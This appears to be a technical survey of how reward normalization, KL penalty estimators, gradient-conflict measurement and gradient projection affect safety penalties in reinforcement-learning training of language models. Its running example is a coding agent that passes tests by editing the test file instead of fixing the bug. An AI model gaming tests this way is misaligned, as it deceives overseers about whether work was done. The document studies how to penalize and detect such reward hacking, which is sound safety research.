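Raising λ from 2 to 10 increases the push against the edit by less than 40% but cuts the difference in advantage between passing and failing from 1.51 to 0.32. At λ = 10, honest failures get a positive advantage because the violation pulls the group's mean reward below theirs. In a group like this one, a very large penalty therefore adds little safety pressure and removes most of the task signal.

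### Normalizing each reward separately

One remedy is to normalize the task reward and the safety score separately, multiply the normalized safety score by λ, and add the two. In the group with mixed results, the test edit would get 1 − 2.65λ, each honest pass 1 + 0.38λ and each honest failure −1 + 0.38λ. The penalty on the edit now grows with λ, while an honest pass stays 2 above an honest failure at every λ. In the group where all eight attempts pass, the edit gets −2.65λ, so λ controls the penalty there too. Groups in which every attempt violates still give no safety signal, because a constant safety score normalizes to zero.

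*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two methods are related. Adding the scores before normalizing is equivalent to normalizing each score separately and multiplying its coefficient by σ_C/σ_S, where σ_C is the standard deviation of that score and σ_S is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. When all attempts pass the task and one violates the safety constraint, σ_S equals λσ_C, so the effective safety coefficient is 1 whatever the value of λ. This distortion matters most if training raises λ in response to violations, because raising it may then have little effect or may weaken the task signal.

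The reinforcement-learning tests included simulated driving, mathematics, and a gridworld in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava, with a target violation rate of 1%. Normalizing the terms separately kept to the limits better than adding them first, while task performance held steady or improved. The lava and driving tasks are the most relevant to safety, but neither tests whether a language model keeps a safe habit.

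#### What GDPO tested

The best-known version for language models is NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which normalizes each reward separately before combining them. The paper gives an example with two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. Summing the rewards before normalizing gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the responses in the second case differ on both rewards. Normalizing separately gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. GDPO then rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

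The researchers compared GDPO with ordinary GRPO in three kinds of reinforcement-learning run.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mathematics (AIME), DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
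| Coding (CodeContests), DeepSeek-R1-7B, three rewards | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Programs with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The tool-calling figures average five runs of 100 steps. In the mathematics runs, correctness under GRPO began to fall after about 400 of 500 steps, while under GDPO it kept rising. None of the tasks concerned safety, but the length limit is the closest parallel to a safety term because it restricts the model and competes with accuracy. On AIME, GDPO recovered nearly all the accuracy GRPO had lost, but did not exceed the untrained model's accuracy.

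Training with GRPO can leave one reward unlearned even after the division by the standard deviation is removed. In the tool-calling runs, this version reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format.

In mathematics runs on a seven-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit, under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues think this is because a model maximizes an easy reward first, almost regardless of its weight. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, changing the weights had a predictable effect. A developer who wants safety to come first could reverse the dependence and give the task reward only for compliant attempts, but an agent would then lose nothing by cheating on a bug it would have failed to fix anyway.

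#### What adding first loses

In *BalCapRL*, Apple researchers Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that adding rewards before normalizing them loses information. They train models to caption images with separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and language. If these rewards are added first, then with the other responses held fixed, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward. All combinations of rewards with the same total therefore give the same advantage, whereas normalizing each reward separately can give different advantages.

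The theorem is correct, but whether the loss is a fault depends on what the developer means by λ. If the developer sets λ = 1 because they consider a faked pass no worse than an honest failure, training should treat the two alike. Separate normalization replaces that judgment with one that varies by group. In the group with mixed results, the edit's advantage turns negative at λ = 0.38 instead of 0.57. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. The condition that a penalty must exceed the reward gap therefore no longer applies as written.

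Separate normalization can also amplify noise. Suppose a safety classifier scores seven attempts at 0.990 and one at 0.989. The difference is probably meaningless, but normalization turns it into an advantage of −2.65, the same as for a real violation. Separate normalization does this in every group, while adding the rewards before normalizing would do it only when the task rewards are equal. Programs usually add a small constant ε to the standard deviation, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) relies on it to stabilize rewards that hardly vary. In the example above, an ε of 0.000001 leaves the advantage at about −2.64, and an ε of 0.01 shrinks it to −0.08. Converting the classifier's score to a yes or no before normalizing avoids the problem, though a false alarm still gets the full negative advantage.

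### A KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

Group normalization also changes the effect of β. If the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and all eight attempts succeed, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, so β cancels, just as λ did. If the penalty is a separate loss, normalization leaves β unchanged but enlarges the reward gradient that the penalty has to balance.

Reward normalization can greatly raise the violation rate. Suppose a violation earns 0.1 more than compliance, the KL coefficient β is 0.5, and the reference model violates in 1% of attempts. With raw rewards, the violation rate settles at 1.2%. With GRPO and an exact KL loss, it settles at about 33% in groups of eight whose rewards differ only by whether each attempt is a violation. The rate would be the same if a violation earned only 0.01 more, because normalization removes the size of the gap.

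#### Estimators that push the wrong way

A program cannot compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from sampled responses, commonly in one of three ways. The ratio r = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is the factor by which the policy has raised a response's probability. An exact KL penalty multiplies each response's ∇ log π by log r. The last column gives the multiplier that results when the program differentiates each estimate as a loss.

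| Estimator | Value | Multiplier as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | log r | 1 |
| k2 | ½ (log r)² | log r |
| k3 | 1/r − 1 + log r | 1 − 1/r |

Only k2 gives the right multiplier. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* why a good estimate of the KL value can have a bad gradient. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a parameter change alters both the value for each response and how often each response occurs. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect. For k1, the gradient from this first effect averages to zero, so using k1 as a loss adds noise and no pull toward the reference model. This mistake is easy to miss because the logged KL value is still correct.

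GRPO's published form uses k3 as a loss. On average, this loss's gradient is that of the reversed divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows where this gradient differs from the correct one. If a violation's probability has risen from 1% to 90%, the correct multiplier is log 90, or 4.5, but k3's is 0.99 and can never exceed 1, however far the policy drifts. For a response that has become much rarer than in the reference model, k3's multiplier grows without limit and can cause very large updates.

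The two penalties also lead to different final violation rates. Consider the model with two kinds of attempt and raw rewards, where a violation earns 1 extra and the starting violation rate is 1%. With β = 0.5, the rate settles at 6.9% under an exact KL penalty. Under the reversed penalty, it settles where p(1 − p) = β(p − 0.01), which is 51%. With β = 0.1, the exact penalty gives the higher rate, 99.6% compared with 90%, because the reversed divergence rises steeply as compliant responses vanish. Developers who use the exact formula to choose β for the reversed penalty can therefore be far off in either direction.

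Tang and Munos call this a bug, while *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* treats k3 as a legitimate penalty, an unnormalized KL divergence. Either way, the penalty differs from the one in the usual formula.

#### What training runs show

The choice between the correct gradient and k3 hardly matters when the model is close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β at 0.001, and the two methods gave similar reward for the same KL divergence. In a second test, they trained the model only to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was far from it at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while k3 reduced it only a little. They suspected that the difference would also appear in long reinforcement learning runs, but did not test this.

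Liu and colleagues ran GRPO for about 200 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with β at 0.5. With k1 as a loss, training was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Both k2 and k3 restrained the policy, and k2 restrained it more tightly.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, using two models of seven and eight billion parameters trained on mathematics. Training was stable when k1 was subtracted from the reward, which gives the correct gradient on average, and when k3 was used as a loss. Using k1 as a loss made some runs unstable, and putting k3 in the reward made training collapse at every β tested. The algorithm subtracts an average from the rewards but doesn't divide by their spread, so a penalty in the reward kept the strength set by β. GRPO does divide by the spread, so the same placement won't give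 the same strength there. The experiments measured task accuracy, not safety, and lower β generally gave higher accuracy.

The ranking also depends on the kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trains models that refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. In these models, k2 was stable, but k3 was unstable because it exponentiates the log ratio of a whole response.

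Even a correct token-level loss can miss part of the regularizer's gradient. An early token, such as a command to open the test file, affects how far all the later tokens stray from the reference model. A loss computed separately at each token ignores this effect, but a penalty in the reward can penalize the early token for the later divergence. Tang and Munos found that including the later terms reduced the KL divergence faster in their imitation test. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) addresses the noise within each token's estimate by summing exactly over the most probable tokens and sampling the rest, which makes both the value and the gradient correct on average.

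Reusing old responses adds another error. Liu and colleagues note that when the KL penalty is a loss, programs commonly omit the correction for responses sampled from an earlier version of the policy. When the penalty is in the reward, the correction that the algorithm already applies covers it too. Developers should check these settings in the library they use. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* cites one open library, open-instruct, that applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss, and Shah and colleagues list the options that put k1 in the reward in three other libraries.

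### Placements compared

The table combines these results with the model of two kinds of attempt, and assumes a reference model that rarely commits violations. It includes a supervised loss on written examples of safe conduct. With two kinds of attempt, the pull of this loss is proportional to p. It is strongest when every attempt is a violation, because the loss doesn't need the policy to produce a safe attempt first.

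| Placement | Violations rare | Violations universal | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to the reward before GRPO normalization | Most groups silent; λ has no effect if all attempts pass | Cancels | Share of groups with both kinds of attempt; mean advantage of violations |
| Penalty normalized separately | Most groups silent; λ scales the push; noise can grow | Cancels | Spread of the safety score in each group |
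| KL in the reward (k1) | Weak near the reference model; normalization can cancel β | Pull depends on differences between attempts | KL before and after normalization |
| KL as a loss (k2) | Weak near the reference model | Weak on average, since few safe attempts remain | KL gradient length; log r on flagged attempts |
| KL as a loss (k3) | Weak near the reference model | Large but erratic, carried by rare safe attempts | Largest value of 1/r; KL gradient length |
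| Supervised loss on safe examples | Weak, since the examples are already probable | Strong | Loss on safe examples kept out of training |

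## Measure the conflict between the two gradients

The two gradients show whether a run's next step to raise the task reward will also damage the safety term, and whether the safety term is strong enough to make up for it. Reward and safety curves show only what the run has already done. Measuring the gradients takes only some extra backward passes, the computations that turn a score into a parameter change. Interpreting them is harder because the cosine between them is usually small, and sampling noise shrinks it further.

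### The procedure

1. Stop at a checkpoint and, without changing the parameters, sample two independent batches of responses to the training prompts.
2. On each batch, compute the reward gradient and the safety gradient in separate backward passes, with the same normalization as in training.
3. Write both gradients as directions of improvement.
4. Take the dot product of the reward gradient from one batch with the safety gradient from the other, for the whole model and for each layer.
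5. Repeat with a few dozen pairs of batches, and again at regular checkpoints.
6. Log the average cosine and its spread, both lengths, the share of pairs with a negative dot product, and the share of batches in which the safety gradient is zero.

The log is small. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two reward gradients at every update and needs only the two squared lengths and the dot product from each pair.

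In step 2, the two gradients should add up to the update that training would make. If the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward before GRPO normalizes it, the program should centre the task reward and the penalty on their own group averages, then divide both by the standard deviation of the combined reward. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent for simulated robots in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. They used PPO, which estimates advantages with a second network called a critic. They gave the critic a separate output for each reward and divided all the advantages by one common scale, which preserved their relative sizes. The coefficient λ doesn't change the cosine between the gradients, but the logged length of the safety gradient should include it.

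Step 3 prevents a sign error. Most programs minimize losses, and a loss gradient points in the direction that increases the loss. The cosine between two loss gradients is still correct because both signs flip, but the cosine between a loss gradient and a reward gradient has the wrong sign, so conflict looks like agreement.

The separate batches in step 4 matter because two gradients from the same responses share their sampling noise. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) derives the cosine for that case. If A and Â are the advantages that two scores give to the same group of responses, and K is the table of dot products between the responses' own gradients ∇ log π, then

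cos θ = AᵀKÂ / (√(AᵀKA) · √(ÂᵀKÂ))

When the responses' gradients are about equally long and nearly perpendicular, K cancels and the cosine is the correlation between the two sets of advantages. In the earlier group with three honest passes, four honest failures and one test edit, that correlation is −0.38. Such a figure measures an update's effect on its own batch, so testing whether the effect carries over to new responses requires a second batch.

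Measuring the cosine separately in each layer reveals conflicts that can cancel out in a measurement of the whole model. If the cosine is −0.8 in one half of a model and +0.8 in the other, and each gradient is equally long in both halves, the cosine for the whole model is zero. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures the conflict in every attention head, one of the parallel units a layer uses to relate tokens to each other. It rescales the cosine to (1 − cos θ)/2, so that 0.5 means no interaction and 1 means direct opposition. It computes the safety gradient only from harmful prompts, so that ordinary requests don't dilute it. The log should include the dot products because, unlike cosines, they can be added across layers.

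### What a small cosine means

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a typical magnitude of about 1/√d. That is 0.03 for a thousand parameters, 0.001 for a million and 0.00003 for a billion. A cosine of −0.05 between the two gradients in a billion-parameter model is therefore about 1,600 times the magnitude expected for random directions.

Real gradients are less random than that, since their noise tends to fall along far fewer directions than the model has parameters. If the noise effectively filled 10,000 directions, the chance level would be 0.01, and a cosine of −0.05 would still stand out. With 400 directions, the chance level would be 0.05. A developer can find the actual level by repeatedly shuffling the safety scores among the responses in each group, recomputing the safety gradient, and measuring how much the cosines vary.

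*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) includes a control of this kind, which shuffles credit among tokens. The paper also shows how much cosines can vary. Across eight checkpoints, the gradient of one token-level reward had a cosine of 0.03 ± 0.16 with a reference gradient, while the gradient of another reward had a cosine of 0.96 ± 0.03. A single reading of −0.05 would be unremarkable for the first reward.

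Sampling noise also makes real conflict look smaller. A batch gradient is the true gradient plus an error that depends on which responses the policy sampled. In so many dimensions, the errors from two separate batches are nearly perpendicular to each other and to both true gradients, so they lengthen the measured gradients but barely change the dot product. If the error is three times as long as the true gradient, the measured gradient is √(1 + 9) = √10 times as long. When both gradients are this noisy, the measured cosine is a tenth of the true one, and a true cosine of −0.30 appears as about −0.03. With batches nine times as large, the error would be as long as the true gradient, and the cosine would appear as about −0.15.

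Cosines from runs with different batch sizes are therefore not comparable, and a cosine that shrinks toward zero during training may mean only that the gradients have become noisier. Gradients from two batches can correct for this noise. The dot product of the two reward gradients estimates the squared length of the true reward gradient, because the errors cancel on average. In the example it would be 1, compared with 10 for the squared length of a single measured gradient. The same calculation works for the safety gradient. Dividing the average reward–safety dot product by the square root of the product of the two corrected squared lengths then recovers the cosine of −0.30. The dot products have to be averaged over batches before the division, because a corrected squared length from only a few batches can be negative.

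The share of steps with a negative dot product, which *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the conflict ratio, also needs a baseline. If the cosines scatter evenly around zero, half of them will be negative. *CORD* (2026) trains a shopping agent by reinforcement learning and by distillation, which makes the policy imitate another model's probabilities. The two gradients conflicted in 1,322 of 2,741 mini-batches, or 48.2%. If the mini-batches were independent, the standard error would be about one percentage point, so this share is within two standard errors of 50%. The gradients may have alternated between strong conflict and strong agreement, or they may have had no consistent relation. Only the sizes of the cosines can distinguish these cases.

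### Why the lengths matter

A cosine gives the angle between the gradients but not the size of the damage. When the update is g_R + λ · g_S, the safety term changes at a rate of

|g_R| · |g_S| · cos θ + λ|g_S|²

The first part is the reward gradient's effect on the safety term, and the second is the safety term's own effect. The safety term gets worse when −cos θ is greater than λ|g_S| / |g_R|, so a slightly negative cosine can be more dangerous than a strongly negative one if the reward gradient is long enough. At a cosine of −0.05, the safety term gets worse once the reward gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient multiplied by λ. At 40 times, it gets worse as fast as it would have improved without the reward. If these two lengths are equal, a cosine of −0.5 only halves the improvement.

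*PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as in conflict when its gradient has a negative dot product with the total gradient, rather than with another task's gradient. Developers who want a single number for an alarm could apply the same test to the safety term. The gradient lengths used in the test should be corrected for noise, which can make a weak gradient look long.

The formula above is accurate only for small steps. Even when the cosine is exactly zero, a longer step along the reward gradient can damage the safety term through curvature. The damage from curvature grows with the square of the step length, so a step ten times as long does about a hundred times as much.

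*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports losses of this sort outside reinforcement learning. Models were trained on one objective and then another using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. During the second stage, the gradients of the two objectives were close to perpendicular, but performance on the earlier objective still dropped. This happened both on data about helpfulness and harmlessness and on data that rated several qualities of each response. The paper attributes the drop to gradual drift, though noise may also have hidden a small but steady conflict.

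Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also studied gradient length in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They used supervised learning to fine-tune chat models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples, selected in different ways, and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. For a Qwen2.5 model, the rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the longest gradients, but only to 5.8% with examples of middling gradient length.

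The comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient length, because the long-gradient examples mostly required very short answers. In a later test with four tasks in sequence, capping gradient length lowered the average success rate of harmful requests only from 36.7% to 31.2%, whereas selecting examples with moderate gradient length lowered it to 10.2%. An example's content seems to matter as well as its gradient length.

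### What researchers have measured

Most published measurements come from supervised training.

Bach and colleagues compared the gradients of individual training examples with the direction from the safety-trained model back to its pretrained version. Over all parameters, the cosines were about 0.006 even where the gradients showed a significant pattern. The researchers therefore introduced TopK-Cosine, which uses only the k parameters that alignment training had changed most. If I is that set of parameters, g the gradient and r the direction back to the pretrained model, then

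TopK-Cosine = (g_I · r_I) / (|g_I| · |r_I|)

For one attention matrix in the last layer of Qwen2.5, TopK-Cosine with k = 1,000 was 0.119 for examples with long gradients and 0.104 for those with medium-length ones. The ordinary cosine was 0.029 and 0.027. TopK-Cosine's larger values are easier to read but no better at detecting the effect. Their correlation with gradient length was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary cosine. TopK-Cosine also has a higher chance level, about 0.03 for a thousand parameters. The middle layers showed no effect, which is another reason to measure each layer separately.

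The sign of these results is doubtful. The paper defines its gradient as that of the loss, and training moves the parameters against that gradient, so a positive cosine would mean a step away from the pretrained model. The paper interprets it as a step back toward that model. Alignment training also changes much besides safety, so the direction back to the pretrained model is not a safety gradient. To adapt the method, a developer could compare the reward and safety gradients on the parameters that earlier safety training changed most.

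Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared a task gradient with a safety gradient in *NeuronGuard*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify the sentiment of film reviews while also training it to refuse harmful requests. The gradients conflicted in "a large fraction" of steps, but the paper gives no figure, so it is hard to say whether they conflicted more often than the half of steps expected by chance. The safety loss also trains the model to refuse when the neurons most involved in refusing are switched off, which may account for some of the conflict.

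The training data can change how much the gradients conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports gradient cosines that fell from 0.02 to −0.16 as the share of harmful examples rose. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, paired the same insecure-code responses with two sets of prompts, one of which presented the code as material for legitimate research or teaching. Gradients from the two sets were often perpendicular or opposed in the final attention projection of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

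However, Giordani centred the gradients before comparing them. If this meant subtracting the average over both sets, the subtraction alone would push the sets toward opposite directions. With sets of equal size, the two average gradients would become exactly opposed, no matter how similar they were before.

*PiKE* is the main evidence for low conflict. Li and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosines between languages seldom fell below −0.1, and those between kinds of text stayed mostly positive. Both started high and declined during training. Even a cosine of −0.1 is much larger in magnitude than chance would produce in models of this size, so the results show weak conflict rather than unrelated gradients. These tasks also all consist of predicting the next token, and a large model can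 get better at all of them together, whereas it can't both earn the most reward and avoid a penalty on the act that earns it.

Very few papers report the cosine between the gradients of a safety reward and a task reward during reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues came close when they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, using a method that checks at every update whether the two gradients agree. More of the method's improvement came from rebalancing gradients that agreed than from handling conflicts. This suggests that the two rewards often pushed the model in the same direction, but it doesn't measure how often they conflicted.

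The result also provides little evidence about reward hacking. The training prompts came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the most helpful response to an ordinary request is usually harmless too. Both gradients came from the same responses, so any agreement between them partly reflects how often the two scores agreed. No one seems to have published cosines for a coding agent with a penalty on cheating, where the same act can raise the reward and incur the penalty.

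| Source | Gradients compared | Model and data | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Task examples and the direction back to the pretrained model | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | Supervised | About 0.006 over all parameters |
| Gao and colleagues | Task and refusal | Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | Supervised | Negative in "a large fraction" of steps |
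| Giordani | Insecure code under two framings | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Supervised | Often zero or negative |
| Li and colleagues | Languages; kinds of text | 750 million and 1 billion parameters | Pretraining | Seldom below −0.1 |
| *CORD* | Task reward and distillation | Qwen3 1.7B, simulated shopping | Reinforcement learning | Negative in 48.2% of mini-batches |
| Fang and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Qwen3 4B, general instructions | Reinforcement learning | Rebalancing agreeing gradients helped more than handling conflicts |

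### Does reinforcement learning avoid conflict by itself?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, argue that reinforcement learning produces much less interference between tasks than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, coding and logic, one after another. On average, accuracy ended 23.1% below the starting model's with SFT and 24.9% above it with GRPO. The cosine similarity between the total parameter changes from different tasks was around 0.00001 with GRPO, which is no more than chance, and 0.1 or more with SFT.

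Zhu and colleagues base their explanation on GRPO's advantages, which sum to zero within each group. Each response's gradient ∇ log π is the group's average plus a remainder. Multiplying these gradients by the advantages and adding them up cancels the average and leaves only the remainders' contributions. The average contains whatever the responses have in common, such as general features of the language, and different tasks may share much of it. Supervised training keeps this common part, so its gradients overlap across tasks. The remainders come from separate prompts and samples, and Zhu and colleagues expect them to be almost perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

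The cancellation is correct algebra. The next step, from cancellation to perpendicular gradients, depends on assumptions that a safety penalty breaks.

On the bug that the agent cannot repair honestly, seven attempts fail and one passes by editing the test file. The task advantages are +2.65 for the edit and −0.38 for each failure, while a penalty on edits gives −2.65 and +0.38. Both sets sum to zero, so the common part cancels from both gradients, but each task advantage is still the exact opposite of the corresponding penalty advantage. The formula from *When Self-Belief Misleads* therefore gives a cosine of −1 for any K. More samples would not reduce the conflict, because the two scores reward opposite outcomes on this prompt.

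The paper's bound allows for this. It limits the size of the cosine to γG / (1 − γ_in G), where G is the number of responses per prompt, γ measures how strongly the remainders of the two tasks overlap, and γ_in measures the same overlap within one task. Zhu and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt, so even if γ_in is zero, the bound exceeds 1 once γ exceeds 1/16. A cosine is never larger than 1, so a bound above 1 doesn't restrict it. This happens when two scores apply to the same responses, because the remainders are then identical and γ is 1.

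A second bound in the paper limits the dot product of the two gradients by how much the responses to a prompt vary. This limits the absolute size of the interference, but two short gradients can have a small dot product and still point in exactly opposite directions.

The argument from randomness is also incomplete. Remainders average to zero within a group, but their products with the advantages cannot average to zero over many groups, or the policy would learn nothing. The nonzero average is the direction the policy learns, and two tasks can push the same way or opposite ways along it even if their prompts are unrelated. For example, an agent could learn to edit test files in one set of repositories and be penalized for it in another.

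Zhu and colleagues state that some pairs of tasks do interfere. They trained one model on logic games and merged its parameter changes with those of the mathematics model. Compared with the separate models, performance fell by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games. Merging the games model with the coding model lowered performance by 3.3% on coding and 4.9% on the games.

The experiments had no safety objective and no KL penalty. The argument also does not cover a supervised loss on safe examples, because that loss's gradient is not weighted by advantages that sum to zero. The common part still cancels from the reward gradient, which removes one source of overlap, but a training example that leaves the test file alone can directly oppose the difference between editing the file and doing honest work. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect little conflict between separate skills,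 but no reason to expect little conflict between a reward and a penalty on how the policy earns it.

### Why one cosine does not predict the endpoint

The directions of the reward and safety gradients alone don't predict which one will prevail. In the earlier toy model with a KL penalty, the log-odds of a violation are the only parameter, so the two gradients always point in opposite directions once the policy has moved. Their cosine is −1 both when β is 1 and the violation rate settles at 2.7%, and when β is 0.1 and the rate settles at 99.6%.

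The relative lengths of the two gradients predict the final violation rate. After 53 time units, the runs with β at 0.5 and at 0.1 still have almost the same violation rate, but the KL gradient, including β, is already about 30% as long as the reward gradient in the first run and only 7% as long in the second. Dividing the shift in log-odds so far by this ratio gives the final shift. This is 0.60 / 0.30 = 2 for the first run, or a final violation rate of 6.9%, and 0.70 / 0.07 = 10 for the second, or 99.6%.

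This forecast requires an exact KL gradient and a constant reward gap. In a language model, changes in phrasing may dominate the KL gradient, so a developer would have to isolate the tokens at which the agent decides whether to commit the violation. No experiment has tested the forecast on a real run.

A cosine approaching −1 can mean that a run is settling, since the two gradients must point in opposite directions to balance. The ratio of their lengths, with λ included, approaches 1 as a run settles, which distinguishes this case from a run that is still getting worse.

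Measurements early in training are the least informative, because a KL gradient starts at zero and a penalty has no gradient in most groups while violations are rare. The relation between the two gradients can also change later. In *PiKE*, the cosines between gradients declined during training, and an incentive that Wang and colleagues measured changed sign in one test.

Measured conflict can still be useful when averaged over a whole run. In 13 simulated robot tasks, Munn and colleagues found that tasks with more conflict gained more from a method that removes it (rank correlation 0.736). Their method protected the task rewards from the regularizers, so the gains do not show that the regularizers remained effective.

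The optimizer can also change the direction of the step. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so parameters with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones. Suppose g_R = (10, 1) and g_S = (1, −2). Their dot product is +8, so the gradients appear to agree. But Adam's first step along g_R is roughly in the direction (1, 1), whose dot product with g_S is −1, so the step conflicts with g_S. Fang and colleagues limit their method's guarantee to the gradient before the optimizer acts on it.

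A developer should also log the dot product of each actual parameter change with the safety gradient, because the sum of these values over the run approximates the total change in the safety term. If the term has fallen further than this estimate, the likely causes are curvature, noise or too few measurements. The sum covers only what the safety term scores, so checking the behaviour itself requires a separate measurement.

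## Remove the conflicting part of a gradient

Projection removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other. If the safety term has a fixed coefficient, a large enough reward gradient will overpower it. Projection can prevent this without requiring a prediction of how large the reward gradient will get. But it protects only the objective whose gradient it leaves unchanged. Some safety training methods project the safety gradient. This protects the model's other abilities from safety training, but it doesn't protect safety from the reward.

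### Deriving the projection

Suppose the reward gradient g_R and the safety gradient g_S have a negative dot product. To stop the reward gradient from damaging the safety term, subtract a multiple a of g_S from it, chosen so that the remainder is perpendicular to g_S:

(g_R − a · g_S) · g_S = 0

This gives a = (g_R · g_S) / |g_S|², so the projected reward gradient is

g_R′ = g_R − [(g_R · g_S) / |g_S|²] · g_S

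A very small step along g_R′ leaves the safety term unchanged. g_R′ is also the closest vector to the reward gradient g_R that doesn't oppose g_S. If the dot product is zero or positive, there is nothing to remove.

If g_R = (1, 0) and g_S = (−0.5, 1), their dot product is −0.5 and |g_S|² is 1.25, so a is −0.4 and the projected reward gradient is (0.8, 0.4). Projecting the safety gradient instead gives (0, 1). In the table, each update is the sum of the two gradients with λ = 1, and progress is the dot product of the update with each original gradient.

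| Gradient projected | Update | Progress on reward | Progress on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain sum) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reward | (0.3, 1.4) | 0.3 | 1.25 |
| Safety | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both (PCGrad) | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If we project the reward gradient, the safety term improves by 1.25, exactly as much as it would without the reward. If we project the safety gradient instead, the reward improves by its full amount, but the safety term does worse than if we had simply added the two gradients.

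A longer reward gradient widens the difference. With g_R = (3, 0), the safety term worsens by 0.25 under the plain sum and by 0.5 if only the safety gradient is projected. It still improves by 1.25 if only the reward gradient is projected, and by 1.0 if both are.

With two terms, each of these updates is still a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the table's example, projecting the reward gradient has the same effect as raising λ from 1 to 1.4 for that step, and projecting the safety gradient points the update in the same direction as lowering λ to 0.67. Projection therefore in effect resets λ at every step, based on the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them, not on how often the policy breaks the rules.

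The final violation rate can depend on which gradient is projected. In the earlier toy model with a penalty on violations, the two gradients always point in opposite directions, so projecting either one removes it entirely. Projecting the reward gradient leaves only the penalty, and any positive λ then drives violations toward zero. Projecting the safety gradient leaves only the reward, and violations rise toward 100% however large λ is. Projecting both makes the update zero, so the violation rate stays where it started. These results assume exact gradients, which are never available in a real run.

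In their supervised fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues choose at random which of two conflicting gradients to project, so that the method favours neither objective over time. In the toy model, the reward then acts alone in half the steps and the penalty in the other half. On average, this is the same as adding the two gradients, but at half the speed, so λ must again exceed the reward gap Δ for the penalty to prevail. Projecting only the reward gradient would give safety priority.

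### PCGrad and its evidence

PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), by Yu and colleagues, is the version that changes both gradients. It doesn't prioritize any task over another. At each step, it compares each task's gradient with the others in random order, removes any part that conflicts, and adds up the results.

In their first theorem, Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex objectives and small steps, PCGrad reaches either the best value of the objectives' sum or a point where the cosine between the two gradients is −1 and training stops. They argue that training is unlikely to stop this way in practice, because noise keeps the cosine measured on a batch from being exactly −1.

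Their second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the summed loss at least as much as an ordinary step. The curvature must be high, the learning rate must be large, and the cosine must satisfy

cos θ ≤ −2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

Gradients of equal length meet the cosine condition only if they point in exactly opposite directions, but a cosine of −0.2 is enough when one is ten times as long as the other. The theorem concerns the sum of the losses, so it guarantees nothing about the safety term alone. The example in the table does not meet the cosine condition. PCGrad beats the plain sum on both objectives there mainly because its update is 44% longer, since the two updates differ in direction by only about three degrees.

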